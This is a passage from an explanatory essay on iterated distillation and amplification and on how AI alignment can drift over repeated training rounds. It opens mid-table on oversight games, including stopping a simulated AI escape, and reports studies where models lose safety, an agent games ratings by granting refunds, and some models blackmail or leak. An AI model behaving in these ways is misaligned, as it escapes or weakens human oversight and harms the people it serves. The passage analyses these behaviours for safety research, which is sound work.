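| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the true side | 51.7% |
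| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. The estimates also assume that each link is independent, but the researchers tested only single links. They measured general capability by a public leaderboard based on people's preferences. They also prompted the models to try to deceive the overseer, so the games may not resemble oversight of a model that has learned to deceive.

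These numbers would be far too low for a safe training scheme. If each repetition of a chain carried a 10% risk of losing control, the total risk would reach 50% after about seven repetitions. With a 1% risk per repetition, it would take about 69.

But the overseers in the games are single models weaker than the AI they check, whereas the overseer in IDA is the amplified system, which should be more capable than the agent it trains. Its advantage is the ability lost in distillation, which is d in Nguyen's arithmetic, so this loss isn't entirely a waste. Even an amplification step with a low ceiling might therefore be valuable for improving oversight while the agent gained its capability from ordinary training, but only while the amplified overseer remained more capable than the agent.

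### Drift over repeated rounds

These calculations treat alignment as something an agent either has or loses at a single check, but in experiments it can also decline gradually. Shao and colleagues tested 7-billion-parameter models every ten steps during 200 steps of training on coding problems the models had set themselves. The models' responses to harmful requests became steadily less safe. In related experiments, safety declined even when the training material contained nothing explicitly harmful. Further safety training reversed only part of the decline, raising one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%.

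The same can happen without any change to the network. A coding agent with 480 billion parameters summarised lessons from its past work over three rounds and then read them before new tasks. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling it to treat the lessons as references rather than rules raised the rate to 66.9%.

In another test, a customer service agent behaved consistently until its safety collapsed at round 60. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund request, received a high rating and concluded that refunds bring high ratings. A developer who had checked the first 50 rounds would have seen no sign of trouble.

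The result most relevant to IDA comes from Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang's *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026). They ran context distillation in a loop, adding a short phrase such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls" as context and using each updated model as the next teacher. They trained the model on 20 harmful requests, all of which it had at first refused or answered safely.

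Neither phrase made the original model more willing to help with harmful requests. But Qwen3 14B complied with 31% of new harmful requests before repeated training with "Excellent" and 97% after. Phi-4, a model of the same size, went from 26% to 94%. Both models kept their ability to do mathematics and follow instructions. The effect was more severe in larger models.

This weakens the inductive argument. A developer who tested "Excellent" once, by adding it to the model's prompt, would have concluded that it did no harm. The danger appeared only when the loop repeated, so passing a test in one round is weak evidence of safety in the fiftieth.

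The experiment is an extreme case, though. The researchers reported results from the point in training where misalignment was highest. The teacher also changed after every small update, which IDA could avoid. Random harmless requests didn't cause the problem, but ones the researchers had selected to cause it did. Nobody would use a remark about owls to make a model more capable, either. Friendly feedback from a simulated user is more worrying, because it had a similar effect. It raised Qwen3's compliance to as much as 64%, even though the user had instructions to accept refusals and praised them.

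A loop can also improve a model's behaviour. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) gave a model a written description of how it should behave and had it invent 7,137 pairs of moral dilemmas. The dilemmas in each pair differed in one decisive fact, such as whether somebody had authorised an action. The model then judged its own answers and trained on the best ones. Its average rate of misbehaviour in tests of blackmail, leaking and letting someone die fell from 79.1% to 3.8%, and its scores on knowledge tests dropped only slightly.

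The written description presumably made the difference, because it defined good behaviour for the model and "Excellent" did not. But Zhang and colleagues report only one round of this training. The model also judged itself, so if it misunderstood part of the description, further rounds could reinforce the mistake.

Alignment may also need continued support after training. In the theoretical model of *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), human control can establish alignment in a population of AIs. After control ends, alignment erodes if aligned AIs are at a disadvantage and people treat all AIs alike. It erodes faster when more generations of AI fit into one human generation. People can prevent this by giving aligned AIs benefits that other AIs don't get.

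Developers could also set a limit on drift. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes thresholds based on how much a system's measurements normally vary, together with a training penalty that protects safety constraints. Developers can miss slow drift if they compare each agent only with the one before. If each round loses 1% of the remaining safety, by whatever measure the developer uses, only 60.5% of the original is left after 50 rounds, yet an alarm set to go off at a 2% loss per round would never go off. Comparing each agent with A[0] would reveal the loss, as long as the tests still worked on a much more capable agent.

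### Two ways around a low ceiling

If one step stops helping, developers can switch to another. An agent that has learned everything in a chemistry library might use that knowledge to design better experiments, then learn from the results. Christiano notes that an obstruction for one step needn't block a combination, so two limited steps can improve an agent further together than either could alone. Nguyen likewise imagined applying IDA repeatedly with increasingly strong methods. But each new step adds its own way of losing alignment, and a flaw that one step introduces can survive all the others. Combining methods as safeguards works best when they fail for different reasons, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) therefore compares the failure modes of influential safety techniques. Debate and decomposition would be a poor pair, because a long argument with a hidden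 flaw can make both fail. An exact proof checker and a human judge might be a better pair, where the task allows it.

Developers could instead start with a more capable human. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "augmentation" to mean making a mind more intelligent when its motives are already acceptable. Drugs, genetic selection or brain implants might give H a better memory or a quicker grasp of difficult subjects, and every copy in the tree would benefit. With a brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a particular person's brain, developers could copy the person directly instead of training a network to imitate them. Each copy could work for a simulated year instead of a day, long enough to learn general relativity before writing about it. This would answer some of the strongest objections to HCH. But nobody can yet emulate a human brain, and biological enhancement may be too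 slow to matter if AI continues to advance quickly. A person who became far more intelligent, or spent a thousand simulated years among copies of themselves, might also come to want different things. Christiano considered it reasonably likely that the process would start from a simple "core" of corrigible reasoning instead of a person. Such a core could be easier to check than a human mind, if somebody can find it.
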